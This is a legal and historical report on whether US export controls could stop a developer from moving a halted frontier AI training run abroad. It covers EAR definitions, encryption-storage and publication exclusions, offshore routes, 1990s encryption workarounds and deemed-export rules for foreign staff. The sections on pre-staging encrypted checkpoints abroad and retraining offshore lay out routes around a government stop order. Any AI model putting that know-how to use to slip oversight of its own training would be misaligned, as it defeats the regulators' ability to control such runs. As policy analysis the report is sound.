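# Export controls on model weights and technical data as a barrier to offshore training

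## Moving a training run abroad and what export law counts as an export

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or information leave a country. Governments wrote most of them for weapons and equipment with military uses, but they also cover computer files and spoken explanations. The United States has twice applied them to artificial intelligence (AI) models, in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced and in a June 2026 order to the developer Anthropic.

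A training run produces a large AI model by gradually adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model gives useful outputs. The run takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips. Suppose a government, worried about what a run may produce, orders the developer to stop it or keep it below a certain size. The developer might consider finishing the run in another country, in a data center it owns or can rent. Export law governs what crosses a border, not training itself, so how far it restricts such a move depends on what the developer has to bring along and which of those things need permission to leave.

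### What would have to move

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and "dual-use" items, the latter having both civilian and military uses. Its January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes how a model is made. Engineers first design the architecture, which is the arrangement of mathematical operations in the model, and write it into code. They then feed large quantities of data through it while an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights. BIS considered the weights the part most worth controlling because competitors can often find the architecture and supporting code in public, or reverse-engineer them with less effort than it takes to train new weights.

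A half-finished run needs more than its weights, however.

| Component | What it is | Form | If it stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the partly trained weights | Intangible | The developer repeats all the computation done so far |
| Optimizer state | Running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, to decide how far to adjust it next | Intangible | Training can resume from the weights alone, less smoothly |
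| Code | The programs that define the model and spread the work across thousands of chips | Intangible | Engineers rewrite it, partly from open-source software |
| Training recipe | The mix of data, the settings, the order of stages, the fixes for failures | Intangible; some of it only in people's heads | Engineers rediscover it by experiment |
| Data | Text, code, images, human ratings of answers | Intangible | The developer collects it again, much of it from the public web |
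| Staff | The engineers who run the training and repair it | Tangible, though their knowledge is not | The developer hires and teaches others |
| Chips | The processors and the data center around them | Tangible | The developer buys or rents capacity abroad |

Most of the items on the list can be sent over a network. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The optimizer state can add several times as much. Chips have to be physically shipped, but they may already be abroad. In its 2025 rule, BIS concluded that US developers might need to build large clusters and store models outside the United States for the country to keep its lead.

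### Items, entries and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of civilian and dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Part 734* of the regulations defines what is "subject to the EAR" and therefore within the agency's jurisdiction. This includes everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also includes foreign-made items if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few countries under the strictest US restrictions. The foreign direct product rules extend the EAR to certain other items made abroad with US technology or equipment.

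Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends largely on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items in which each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The January 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether the exporter has to apply for a license, which is permission for a particular export. A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions go ahead without applying. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. They can go to most destinations without a license, though not to embargoed countries, to recipients that BIS has blacklisted or for certain forbidden uses.

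*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS removed ECCN 4E091 from the list, effective November 19, 2026. That leaves no entry written for model weights. Unless another entry covers them, a developer's private weights therefore fall into the residual category, EAR99, which means that BIS has jurisdiction over them but the developer can export them to most countries without a license. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company at short notice, without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took that form.

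### Sending, carrying and explaining

*Part 734* counts "the sending or taking of an item" from the United States to another country as an export, by whatever means and even if the item isn't sold and its owner doesn't change. An engineer in California who copies a checkpoint to the company's own server in Norway has exported it. If a colleague later copies the file from Norway to the United Arab Emirates, that is a reexport. If the Norwegian subsidiary gives it to another firm in Norway, that is an in-country transfer, which covers any change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The United States claims authority over all three.

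Exporting includes taking something out of the country, so an engineer who flies to Oslo with training code on a company laptop exports the code on departure, even if nobody else ever opens the file. Requiring a separate license for every such trip would make business travel impractical, and the license exceptions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) include one for temporary exports and another for baggage. A checkpoint taken abroad to stay there is unlikely to count as a temporary export.

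The least obvious kind of export is explaining a method to a foreign colleague. The EAR control "technology" as well as objects, and the definition reproduced in the Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions* covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in any form, including speech. *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from the US national laboratory SLAC, includes design, design research and design analysis in "development". A training recipe easily fits that description. An engineer who explains it to a foreign colleague on a call to London has "released" technology, and the release is an export. Releasing it to foreign staff inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to their home country, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. Two Americans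 may discuss the same recipe in the United States without exporting anything. Under *Part 734* they may also do so within one foreign country, as long as no foreign or prohibited person receives it.

The limits of what counts as a release are disputed. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order, builds on that explanation. It calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a customer's exchange with a model as a release, because the customer never sees weights, architecture or source code. The essay adds that access to the weights themselves probably is a release. This is the relevant point for a training run, because whoever continues the run has to work with the weights directly.

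All these acts are exports whether or not the item needs a license. As long as a recipe or a checkpoint counts as EAR99, the engineer on the London call exports it lawfully and without paperwork. The broad definition matters when BIS adds an entry to the control list or sends a company a letter, because every file transfer, trip and conversation that already counted as an export may then need a license.

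### What the law leaves out

The largest exclusion is for published information. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. Sending a manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors or journal editors also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Harvard Law Review traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, gives a practical reason in the case of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he observes that nobody can contain their distribution once they are released.

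The exclusion covers much of what a foreign training team would need. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* concludes that the EAR exempt most open-source software, and much of the software commonly used to train AI is open source. The exclusion does not cover a developer's private code or closed weights, but the developer could take a checkpoint out of the EAR by publishing it. As of August 2026, Section 734.7 made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that machines can use to produce guns, but not for model weights. A developer under a stop order could in principle publish the checkpoint and resume training abroad from the public copy. That would be a major sacrifice, since every competitor would have the checkpoint too, and the stop order could itself forbid publication. An open license that bars users from redistributing the weights might also fail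 the "without restrictions" test.

Section 734.8 excludes fundamental research from the EAR. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions on proprietary or national security grounds. Without this exclusion, a university group with foreign members might need a license to hold a seminar. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly delays publication to check a paper for patentable or confidential material. But a decision to keep results private makes the technology or software subject to the EAR from then on. An AI company's paper on a new training method can therefore qualify if its researchers are free to publish, while the weights and unpublished code behind the paper remain subject to the EAR.

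Encryption works differently, because it excludes a way of moving things and not a kind of thing. In a 2016 rule BIS updated the EAR for electronic transmission and cloud storage, where a file may pass through servers in several countries without anyone there being able to read it. Section 734.18 now provides that sending, taking or storing technology or software is no export at all if four conditions hold:

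- the material is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it, so that it is never readable between sender and intended recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

The exclusion applies even if the sender and the recipient are the same person, so a developer that fears a future order could keep an encrypted copy of each new checkpoint in a Norwegian data center without exporting anything. The copy is useless for training until someone decrypts it, and the exclusion doesn't cover decryption. Any act that releases technology "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorization as an export to that person would. This wording appears to cover even an American engineer who unlocks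 a company file on a machine abroad. Section 734.19 also covers handing over "access information", for which BIS gives decryption keys, network access codes and passwords as examples. Doing so needs authorization wherever handing over the weights would, if the sender knows that an unauthorized release will follow. A developer whose weights need a license could therefore lawfully store the encrypted files abroad in advance, and would need authorization only to decrypt them or hand over the key. Export law ordinarily poses no barrier to sending EAR99 weights to Norway.

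### Three routes abroad

A developer can take the run out of the country in three ways, and export law touches each at a different point.

A developer can move a checkpoint by copying the weights, optimizer state and code to a foreign cluster and resuming training there, which preserves the computation already done. This is the clearest export of the three because the developer sends identifiable files on an identifiable date, and a control on weights directly targets it.

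Retraining from scratch abroad sends no weights across the border, so a control on weights alone does not cover it. The developer pays for all the computation again and has to move the recipe, the private code and the people who understand them. A control on technology would cover this route, but the export may consist of conversations, which leave less trace than a file transfer. The new weights are a foreign product, and US law reaches them only through the rules on US content or on direct products. The January 2025 rule had a direct product provision for this case, covering weights that anyone trained abroad on controlled chips. The provision applied only to weights under ECCN 4E091, so it no longer covered anything once BIS removed that entry.

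Engineers in the United States can train a model on a foreign cluster by uploading code and data and controlling the run remotely, in which case the weights are created abroad. BIS has held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity is a service and not an export. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) concluded from this that a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of what its customers store, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the burden of compliance then falls on the user. A developer that uploads private code to a cluster in Norway is thus the exporter of that code. If it later downloads the finished weights to California, they become subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, and sending them out again is an export. The authority for these conclusions is limited. Nixon Peabody noted that the BIS opinions cover a limited range of situations,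 and the request that BIS answered in 2009 concerned customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", which is quite different from training a frontier model.

A November 2026 rule narrows the old position, mainly for Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips that they know will go into data centers supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that this materially narrows the 2009 view without entirely overturning it. The rule does not target US developers. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but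 exempts chips for companies headquartered in the US if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A US developer could therefore still equip its own cluster in Malaysia without a license, but a local firm that wanted to rent a cluster to that developer would need a license for new chips.

Developers can also combine these routes, for example by uploading a checkpoint to a foreign cluster and directing the rest of the run from home. The upload is still an export. The engineers also remain under the jurisdiction of the government that issued the stop order, which can forbid them to operate the run without relying on export law, wherever the chips are.

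## Encryption controls in the 1990s and the development work that moved abroad

The best-documented case of developers working around a control on software and know-how dates from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, while American software firms wanted to sell the same products abroad as at home.

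### From munition to ordinary export

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as weapons. The controls depended largely on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. Firms could generally export 40-bit products, while customers in the United States could buy 128-bit ones.

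On December 30, 1996, the Commerce Department took over control of non-military encryption exports under the EAR. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), required a license for every destination except Canada. Mass-market 40-bit programs could qualify for release after a single review. For two years, firms could also export 56-bit products if they committed to developing "key recovery", which lets officials with legal authority decrypt a user's data without the user's knowledge.

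The rule also denied encryption software exclusions that the EAR gave other software. It stayed under control even after publication, and posting it on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep them out. A foreign product containing any controlled US encryption code needed US permission for reexport.

The agency refused few applications. In fiscal year 1998 it received 1,753, approved 1,575 and denied 13, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's report *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. These figures leave out firms that never applied because they expected a refusal or did not want to build key recovery. The government relaxed the rules in steps from 1998. In September 1999 it announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most users outside "terrorist countries" after a technical review, according to the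 Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It issued new regulations in January 2000.

### The rule on technical assistance

A control on code alone left a gap. Much of the mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a firm could leave its American code at home and have programmers abroad write a new version. Section 744.9, which the December 1996 rule added to the EAR, narrowed this gap. It required US persons to get a license before giving foreigners technical assistance or training with the intent of helping them develop or manufacture encryption abroad, if the product would have needed a license as a US export.

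"US person" meant citizens and permanent residents wherever they were, companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone inside the United States. An American engineer who flew to Moscow without any code and helped a Russian team repair its own encryption program could break the law. This mattered more for offshore development than the control on code, because a firm could have its code rewritten abroad but could not have its American engineers help the people rewriting it.

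The rule had limits. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself establish the forbidden intent. A subsidiary incorporated abroad was also not a US person, although a foreign branch of the American parent was. Foreign employees of such a subsidiary could write strong encryption as long as no US person helped them. (Present rules on US persons' support depend mainly on what the foreign work is for, such as weapons or military intelligence.)

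Under another provision, US encryption software kept its US origin even after being "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" abroad, and later software based on it was also subject to the EAR. A firm that wanted to sell a foreign-made product free of US control therefore had to be able to show where the code came from and who had helped write it.

### Four ways around the controls

C2Net, an American company that sold secure web software, did all its development outside the United States, according to a mailing-list message by its president, *Re: SafePassage Brings Strong Crypto to Web Browsers Worldwide* (Parekh, 1996). Parekh wrote that the company did not export software with "hooks", places where a foreign customer could plug in encryption, because that was illegal. The short message does not explain how C2Net's American managers directed foreign programmers without assisting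 them. It also does not mention any delay, but C2Net was already developing abroad and had no work to move.

Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, tried to sell a foreign product under its own name. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) reported on May 19 that Sun would license encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet rocket scientists. Sun owned a tenth of Elvis+ and planned to ship the product from distributors in third countries, so that it would not be exported from the United States. In an article that Farber (1997) forwarded to the *IP* mailing list, Jim Bidzos, president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the government had to stop Sun or Sun's competitors would probably do the same.

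The arrangement's weak point was that Americans might have helped Elvis+. The company had used a protocol that Sun published two years earlier, and the law firm Steptoe had warned that the government might treat that publication as an export of technical data, though it doubted that this position would survive a constitutional challenge. Steptoe's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked for the product's source code. Sun missed its August 1997 shipping date. In March 1998, nine months into its inquiry, Commerce was still examining whether Sun had assisted Elvis+, according to a Wall Street Journal article that EKR (1998) reproduced in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*. A Sun vice president said he saw signs that the inquiry had found no irregularities. By then the manager behind the plan had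 left to start a European company with the founder of Elvis+, and they intended to employ much of the Elvis+ software team.

Volunteers found a quicker way to export Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann. The 1996 rule did not control printed source code, although the government reserved the option to restrict print that a scanner could read. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of version 5.0 as a book. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how activists took its 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, to Norway. They scanned the pages and converted them back into text, and about 80 volunteers corrected the errors. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, Antonomasia (1997), one of the proofreaders, complains that the scanning software garbled variable names and even the checksums meant to catch mistakes.

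The PGP 5.0 source code appeared on a University of Oslo website by mid-August, about two months after publication. A Dutch site had posted an electronic copy earlier, with no claim that it had been exported legally, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. For version 5.5, the publisher used clearer type and supplied a repair program. Two people scanned the books and corrected 5,000 pages in about 100 hours between Christmas and January 5, 1998, according to one of them, whose reply Camphausen (1998) published in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*.

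RSA sought government approval to develop encryption abroad. On January 6, 1999, it announced an encryption toolkit from a new subsidiary in Brisbane, where it had hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, the Australians who wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library. Bellovin (1999) relays in *RSA's Australian deal* that Commerce had approved the arrangement on condition that no US technology or personnel went into the product. *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley*, in American Banker, reports that the negotiations with Commerce took "months". According to Tech Monitor, Bidzos argued that RSA could compete with foreign rivals only by moving production offshore.

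The most detailed account of those months is McLellan's *RSA Down Under* (1999). McLellan consulted for RSA's parent company but had the story second-hand. By this account, Young and Hudson had to prove to US examiners that their code did not derive from American work. Young discarded and rewrote any module whose non-American origin he could not document. He rewrote one cipher, RC4, from published conference proceedings, and RSA engineers then presented the original American code to show that the two versions differed. Officials in both countries eventually certified the product as entirely Australian, about a year before the United States lifted its restrictions on most such exports.

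Contemporary accounts mention no prosecution over any of these four workarounds. Federal investigators had pursued Zimmermann for three years over the spread of earlier versions of PGP on the internet, but the government dropped the case in 1996.

### The lawsuits over source code

Three Americans challenged the controls in court, arguing that the First Amendment protects code as speech. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether the controls covered a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book to be exported but classified the disk as a munition. A federal district court in Washington rejected Karn's challenge in 1996. It assumed that the code was speech but held that the government was regulating what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the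 Commerce Department had taken over the controls, so the decision was never upheld on appeal.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the EAR's licensing of encryption source code was a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which US courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority considered little better than none. The regulations also set no deadline once an application reached the president, and they excluded judicial review.

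The ruling lasted less than five months before the court's chief judge withdrew it on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed the rules, and a district judge dismissed what remained of the suit in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor, lost in the district court, which found that encryption source code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It told the lower court to reconsider Junger's claims under the January 2000 regulations, but did not strike down the controls. Later courts have read the decision as applying intermediate scrutiny, a test that allows the government to restrict speech if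 the restriction serves an important interest, is not aimed at the ideas expressed, and burdens no more speech than necessary.

These decisions give a developer limited help in challenging export controls on model weights. The Bernstein majority reasoned that people write and read source code to express ideas, and contrasted it with object code, the version that a computer executes. Weights are closer to object code, because a training algorithm produces them and no engineer can learn a method by reading the numbers as a programmer can by reading source code. The government argued in 1996 that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not its informational value, and that argument applies to weights at least as well.

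A researcher who wanted to publish weights for others to study would have a better free-speech claim than a developer copying a secret checkpoint to its own server in Norway, because the researcher would be taking part in a scientific exchange, while the developer has no audience. The training code and a written account of the recipe resemble Bernstein's program and paper much more closely than weights do, so a license requirement for publishing them would be easier to challenge. The objection to unlimited official discretion could also help a company that receives an is-informed letter, but only if a court first accepts that the letter restricts expression.

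### How far the comparison holds for a training run

A few skilled people with ordinary computers could write strong encryption software. Young wrote the SSLeay library almost alone. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States as of May 1999, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. They judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. An industry group helped pay for their survey, and Commerce maintained that American encryption was superior on the whole, but foreign customers still had many alternatives.

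A large training run needs a cluster that few organizations can build, which makes its weights much harder to replace than encryption code. Young could rewrite a suspect module from a published description, but replacing a trillion weights would require repeating the training. Printing the weights would also be impractical. At 2,000 bytes to a page, the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would fill a billion pages, and the scanner that the PGP volunteers used would need about 950 years to read them. A license requirement for weights could therefore delay a developer far longer than the control on code delayed RSA, though it would be less effective against a developer willing to retrain from scratch on a cluster abroad.

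Staff might also be harder to replace. None of the four workarounds depended on sending an American team abroad. RSA hired Australians who had already written most of what it wanted to sell, and Sun licensed a Russian product. A developer moving a half-finished training run would want the engineers who know its faults, and a rule modelled on section 744.9 could bar the Americans among them from helping a foreign team anywhere in the world. Such a rule could delay a training run more than it delayed encryption products, especially if few engineers outside the country had trained models on that scale.

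Sun's experience also shows that a company's other business with the government can make it more cautious. Its lawyers had advised that it could sell the Russian software without permission, but Sun was a major government supplier and chose to wait for Commerce. The PGP volunteers, who had no government contracts to protect, posted their code as soon as it was ready.

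## US deemed-export rules for foreign staff

The deemed-export rule treats a release to foreign staff as an export to their home country. A control on AI code or weights could therefore affect a developer's workforce as soon as it took effect, even if the developer had no plans to move a training run.

### How the rule works

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023), an employer needs a deemed-export license to give controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license.

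The deemed-export rule defines "foreign" by legal status. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) or "protected persons", who include refugees and people granted asylum. It applies to everyone else, including students, tourists and employees on work visas, however long they have lived in the country. The definition of protected persons comes from the US immigration statute that forbids employers to discriminate against these groups over their citizenship status. Without the exemption, an employer might need a government license to give work to someone it cannot lawfully reject for being foreign.

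The rule covers technology and source code "but not object code". Someone who reads a program's source code can learn how it works, beyond what they would learn by running it. Because object code is excluded, an employer does not need a license each time a foreign employee uses a controlled program on an office computer.

Whether deemed-export rules restrict foreign staff's access to model weights depends largely on how BIS classifies the weights. The January 2025 rule listed them as technology, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. If BIS listed them as software instead, a laboratory could argue that they are object code and that foreign staff in the United States may handle them freely.

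Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. A code review or a meeting about why a run keeps failing probably reveals something about the training recipe, while a walk through a server hall does not. Sharing open-source code or published papers does not count as a release.

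The release counts as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. A release to this person is an export to the UK, even when the person visits Germany or comes to the United States. The rules for military items are stricter. Boston College explains that they cover every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is therefore treated as only Canadian under the EAR, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the military rules.

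### From the 1990s to the first AI control

The rule dates from the 1990s. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces an early version, which treated a release as an export to the foreign national's "home country or countries". That wording left unclear how the rule applied to people with ties to several countries.

In June 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote this and many other definitions, partly to align them more closely with the military rules. The new text treats a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It also ties a release to what an inspection reveals, so potential access alone does not count. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release either, according to the Harvard Law Review. A foreign engineer with access to a controlled repository has therefore received nothing until she opens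 it. A cautious laboratory would remove her access anyway, because otherwise it might later have to prove that she never used it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gave the deemed-export rule more to cover. The law requires a process for setting new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Much of what is valuable in an emerging technology is source code and know-how, which is what a deemed export releases.

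BIS first used this mandate on AI software in January 2020, when it controlled programs specially designed to train neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The control was narrow. To fall under it, a program had to let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface. It also had to standardize the scale, color and rotation of those examples, train a network on them, and use the network to find more such objects.

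Exports to every country except Canada required a license. A firm that wrote such a program therefore needed a license before showing the source code to a German or Indian engineer on a work visa, but not to a Canadian. The entry covered software but not technology, so the firm could still explain the underlying method to all of them.

BIS had placed the geospatial control in a temporary series, which it uses while it decides on a permanent classification. The control lapsed in January 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 46 technologies that BIS had identified for control under the 2018 mandate. The controls on 45 of them were multilateral, meaning that the United States had agreed on them with other countries. The geospatial control was the only unilateral one.

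### How many licenses, and how fast

Deemed exports are a small part of the licensing system. In fiscal year 2002, BIS approved 777 licenses for China, of which 40 percent, or about 310, were for deemed exports. The number for Chinese citizens was similar two decades later. A breakdown for 2021, attributed to BIS, shows 281 approved deemed-export licenses for Chinese citizens, 182 for Iranians, 99 for Indians, 32 for Mexicans and 22 for French citizens. The 15 nationalities listed account for about 700 licenses, while BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* gives a total of 40,765 applications of all kinds.

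BIS approved 87 percent of those 40,765 applications, denied 2 percent, and returned the rest without a decision. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the government approved about 70 percent of applications involving China that year, after an average of 77 days, compared with about 40 days for all applications. These rates include applications for machines and chips as well as staff, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI laboratory could expect. They probably also overstate the chances of a doubtful application, because companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

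Licensing has slowed. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 38 days in fiscal year 2023. A 43-day government shutdown contributed to the increase. Some companies wait much longer than the average. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, 66 percent of respondents had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent for one to two years.

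A laboratory that doesn't know whether its code is on the control list can ask BIS for a classification. In fiscal year 2023, a classification took an average of 201 days, more than five times as long as a license. Most companies can instead classify their own products, but they risk getting it wrong.

Deemed-export licenses can come with security conditions, but the government has been slow to check whether employers follow them. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Commerce set up a program to monitor compliance. In 2011 GAO found that Commerce still had none. A senior BIS official has since told Commerce's inspector general that the agency carried out the 2002 recommendation, but the inspector general did not verify the claim. In a 2025 audit of export licensing in general, GAO found that BIS had removed some license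 conditions it called redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. GAO wanted BIS to consult the other reviewing agencies before removing conditions.

### The exemption for chip technology

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them, and related software and technology. Applications to send the newly listed items to China faced a presumption of denial. After discussions with the National Security Council and three other departments, BIS excluded deemed exports from these license requirements. A Chinese citizen at an American chip company could therefore keep working with AI chip designs that the company could not send to China without a license.

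The agencies had concluded that license requirements for such staff could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead. BIS also relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign employees could see, reasoning that companies have strong motives to protect their secrets. The inspector general objected that BIS did not assess whether those systems worked, and warned that controlled technology could reach China's military.

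In a later audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded that BIS licensing officers' handling of China applications adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approved exports. According to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the inspector general did not object to the decision to exclude deemed exports, but was concerned about what BIS did afterwards to limit the risk.

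The January 2025 rule on model weights also exempted staff, while the June 2026 order to Anthropic expressly included the company's foreign employees.

### Four employees at one laboratory

The rule matters a great deal to AI laboratories because many of their researchers come from abroad. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a proxy for nationality, and many of these researchers have since become permanent residents or citizens, whom the rule does not affect. The share who would need a license is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, and it varies with how many employees each laboratory has helped to get green cards.

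Consider a US laboratory with four engineers who all work on the same private training code.

| Employee | Country that counts | Code is EAR99 | Code or weights listed for every country | Listed for every country but Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | China | No license | License | License |
| Indian citizen on a US work visa | India | No license | License | License |
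| Indian citizen with permanent residency in Canada, on a US work visa | Canada | No license | License | No license |
| Canadian citizen with a US green card | None | No license | No license | No license |

As long as the code is EAR99, all four can read it, unless BIS has blacklisted one of them or the laboratory knows of a forbidden use. A worldwide listing without a staff exemption would immediately require the laboratory to keep the first three engineers away from the code until it had licenses for them, and the Chinese engineer might well wait longest. All four could still use open-source tools, read published papers and run compiled programs.

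How the rules apply to weights is less certain. Working with weights directly is probably a release, but an engineer can start a job that loads a checkpoint onto a cluster and follow its progress on a graph without opening the file. The laboratory could argue that this is not a release because it reveals nothing to the engineer. BIS could answer that anyone able to copy the file already has the technology, though its 2016 explanation about potential access would count against that argument.

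### Foreign staff at a site abroad

A similar rule covers work outside the United States. If a laboratory's Norwegian subsidiary shows US-controlled code to an Indian engineer in Oslo, that is a deemed reexport to India. Showing it to a Norwegian colleague there is not a deemed reexport, because the code has already gone to Norway.

Section 734.20 of the EAR exempts many such releases if the foreign site is authorized to receive the technology. The site can share it with employees whose home countries could receive it without an individual license. It can also share it with regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, if the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States. Group A:5 consists mainly of close US partners and includes Canada and India.

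For other regular employees, such as the Chinese engineer, the site needs procedures to prevent diversion and must meet one further condition. This is usually either a security clearance from the host government or a signed non-disclosure agreement plus screening for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries. Such contacts include regular travel to China and keeping a home there, and BIS presumes that an employee who has them poses a risk of diversion. A Chinese engineer who visits her parents in China every year might therefore fail the screening, although under the regulation nationality alone does not bar access.

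These rules can make it easier for a foreign engineer to work on controlled code abroad than in the United States. Suppose BIS requires a license to export the training code to any country, then licenses the laboratory to send it to its Norwegian site. The Indian engineer could work on it in Oslo under the A:5 exemption, but would need an individual license to do the same work in California. The exemptions don't help a developer that wants to move a run against the government's wishes, because BIS could refuse the license for the site.

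### Whether the rule would stop work at home first

Rozenshtein argues that a control on weights would do more harm at home than abroad. In the short term, it could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government. In the long term, it would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. His argument concerns customers' access to a finished model, but it applies even more directly to a half-finished training run, because foreign engineers in California need the code every day, while a transfer to Norway would happen at most once.

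A worldwide listing would ban unlicensed transfers abroad and unlicensed access by foreign staff from the same day, but the ban on access would work more reliably. A law-abiding laboratory would immediately withdraw its foreign engineers' access and lose their work. The ban on transfers would matter only to a developer that was planning to move abroad, and a developer prepared to break the law might still copy the files.

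The harm from losing foreign staff also depends on what the government wants to stop. If it has already ordered a laboratory to halt a training run, it loses little when that run's engineers lose access. But a list entry applies to every developer whose code or weights fit the description, including developers whose training the government wants to continue. An is-informed letter to one company avoids this problem, although it could still interrupt that company's safety work on the same model.

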